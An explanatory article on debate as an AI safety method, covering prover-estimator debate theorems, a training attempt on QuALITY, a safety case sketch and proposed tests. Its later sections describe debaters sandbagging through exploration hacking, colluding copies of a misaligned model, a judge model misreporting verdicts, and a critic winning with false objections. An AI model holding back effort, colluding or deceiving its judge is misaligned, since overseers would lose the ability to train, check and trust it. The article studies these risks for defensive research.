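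The number of debates that training needs for a clear reward signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is 243 debates for ρ = 3 and 59,049 for ρ = 9. When ρ = 9, the protocol does no better than a critic that picks one of nine subclaims at random each round.

The theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can. If stable arguments exist and the prover can answer every subclaim in them correctly, the prover gives the right answer to almost every question at every such equilibrium. If there is no stable argument for a true answer, the prover may not be rewarded for honesty, but it still gains nothing by lying.

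The original 2025 proof in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defined stability incorrectly. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision lists them as authors.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. For her, the difficulty had always been how to accept honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones, and prover-estimator debate still works badly for proofs that need every step to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a proof-checking program, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. That seems sensible, though much of the reasoning in a research project fits neither category.

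The theorem also supports weaker conclusions about training than it first appears to. The estimator needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover if each claim has very few subclaims. But the bound includes a factor of 2^(3k), where k is the number of subclaims per claim, and this factor is about 134 million for nine subclaims. The proof also builds the estimator by gradient descent using the true answers, which no developer would have, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one.

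### A protocol with a guarantee for each question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the revised paper, describes a simpler protocol. The prover says which subclaims are true and which are false. The critic then calculates how many of these answers would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. If the argument is too fragile, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The judge checks the last one.

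If the prover says that six of the nine studies are sound but the claim is false, at least two of the six must be bad, so a random choice among them finds a bad one at least a third of the time. If the prover says that only five are sound, a single bad study would overturn the majority. ρ would then be 5, which exceeds the limit of 3, so the prover would lose immediately.

The prover-estimator theorem holds on average over many questions, and the estimator's best strategy may depend on the prover's in complicated ways. The new guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. The critic also doesn't have to judge whether any subclaim is true. It only does a calculation and makes a random draw, so in principle a script could play its role, and only the prover would need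 training.

The disadvantage is that a lie may rarely get caught. With ρ = 3 and five rounds, an honest prover always wins, but a dishonest prover that hides its lie well might lose only one debate in 243. In the earlier notation, the prover's gain from being correct, a − b, could be as small as 0.004. Developers could debate each answer hundreds of times, but that would take hundreds of times as much compute.

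Li and colleagues prove that no protocol for these problems can do substantially better if the only way to learn what a person would conclude is to ask them. But a good code reviewer often has a hunch about where the bug is, and the protocol doesn't use such hunches. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could beat this limit by using the critic's own knowledge.

### An attempt to train the players

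In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first complete attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long texts, with separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B as prover and estimator. Both could read the text. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the human judge and labeled subclaims as true or false.

The estimator trained on these labels after every batch of debates to reduce its Brier score. The prover trained on every fifth batch with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. It received a higher reward for finding subclaims where the estimator was wrong and for making arguments that led to the right answer. A penalty kept the prover close to the original model.

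Neither player learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated throughout training, and its accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs stayed almost as likely under the original model as before training. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a published debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave all of them a probability near 50%.

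Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't support their conclusion that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale. They argue that the theory's incentives don't match what gradient training can learn. But the main run had at most 100 batches, which gave the prover no more than 20 updates, so it isn't surprising that it barely changed. So few updates also make it hard to accept their claim that the players converged to strategies that exploit the estimator. They list the small models and shallow debates among their limitations.

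The rewards also differed from those in the theory, where a judge checks only the final subclaim and the estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. Instead, the estimator trained directly on labels from stronger models. Under the theoretical rewards, an estimator stuck near 50% would be easy to beat, because a prover that could correctly classify the last subclaim as true or false could earn about 0.5 just by saying whether the estimate was too high or too low.

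The experiment shows how the players' weaknesses can reinforce each other. When subclaims make little sense, the labels become noisy, the estimator can't learn from them, and the prover's reward carries little information about what it did well. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator first, on a selected set of coherent subclaims, and freezing it while the prover learns. As a control, they could also train the same prover on the same questions for 20 updates with an answer key as the reward. If it still barely changed, the debate's incentives couldn't be the cause.

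### Equilibria that training may not reach

Even with capable models, a proof about equilibria doesn't establish what training will produce. Gradient training makes outputs more likely only if the model already produces them sometimes. A prover that never splits a problem sensibly will therefore never receive the reward the game offers for doing so.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always learns against an opponent that has adapted to it. Guan and Hou followed this advice, but their estimator wasn't good enough for the extra updates to help.

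In their 2025 safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues set out what else would have to be true. They imagine an AI company that uses a debate-trained system for its own research and must show that the system won't sabotage the work. The table lists the main assumptions behind the claim that debate training makes the system honest.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Support in the sketch |
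|---|---|---|
| Players with realistic computing power can play well enough | No amount of training produces honest play | A mathematical proof, still to come in 2025 |
| Training gets close to the best strategies | Training stops at worse ones | Weak, since the results cover only games small enough to write out as a table |
| The players don't hold back winning moves | The reward levels off, and training looks finished | Only early ideas |
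| People's verdicts have no large systematic errors, and the judge model imitates them well | Training rewards answers that suit people's biases | Trial debates on questions with known answers |
| Small errors in the parts don't change the conclusion | Nearly optimal play isn't good enough | None yet |

The prover-estimator theorem has since provided a version of the first item for stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case for safety on this basis.

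### Holding back and colluding

The third assumption rules out exploration hacking, where a model avoids its best arguments so that training can't reinforce them. AISI gives the example of a debater that could expose a flaw in an argument but chooses not to, so the judge reaches the wrong conclusion. If none of the eight critiques in a group mentions the flaw, the update can't reinforce pointing it out, and the developer sees the same flat reward curve as if there were no flaw.

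Buhl and colleagues and AISI both propose a test in which developers freeze one player and keep training the other against it. Suppose the proposer's average reward levels off at 0.75, and the developers then freeze the proposer and train the critic for longer. If the proposer's reward stays close to 0.75, that suggests it was already playing about as well as it could. If its reward falls to 0.5, training hadn't reached an equilibrium, because at an equilibrium no critic could push it that low. The test doesn't show whether the proposer was holding back on purpose or just needed more training, but a developer would have to fix the problem either way.

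A weak judge makes the results harder to interpret. The critic in the MATH project learned to win with false objections, and a critic that did so in this test would lower the reward of even an honest proposer. It is more dangerous if the critic is also holding back, because the proposer's reward then stays high and the test is falsely reassuring. Developers can partly check for this by sampling many critiques from a model they trust and keeping the best one. If it beats the trained critic's critique, the trained critic has missed or withheld something.

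Two players collude when they hold back for each other's benefit. If both care only about reward, they have no reason to collude, because one player's gain is the other's loss. But two copies of a misaligned model might share another goal, such as getting a false answer accepted, and the critic might give up reward for it. This collusion would be fragile if the critic sometimes raised an objection that won votes by accident. Such an objection would earn an above-average reward, so training would make objections like it more common. Collusion can therefore survive training only if the players are also very good at exploration hacking.

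Using an unrelated model as the critic would make collusion less likely, but it conflicts with the condition that the estimator must have access to the same knowledge as the prover. A prover could hide flaws in its argument from a model that works differently.

Buhl and colleagues expect a model trained to imitate human verdicts to do most of the judging. That model might also misreport those verdicts to help a debater. They suggest testing whether the judge model is capable of such deception, but they aren't sure a test could rule out that ability in a very capable judge.

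### What a judge misses when it sees only the last claim

Breaking arguments into parts also lets a debater define a term differently in different subclaims, as Buhl and colleagues point out. For example, a prover could argue that a drug is "effective" because it lowers blood pressure, and then that "effective" drugs prevent heart attacks, using a stricter sense of the word in the second claim. Each subclaim might be true by itself, and a judge that sees only one wouldn't notice the switch. Cross-examination, an older form of debate that punishes inconsistent answers, can catch this, but prover-estimator debate can't.

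Human bias causes a related problem. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asks what happens if people tend to disbelieve claims that sound negative. The prover chooses the wording, so it could phrase the subclaims so that people's verdicts contradict each other. The estimator would then lose reward either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving replies that systematic bias can break the method, and that protocols that withstand some kinds of bias still need research.
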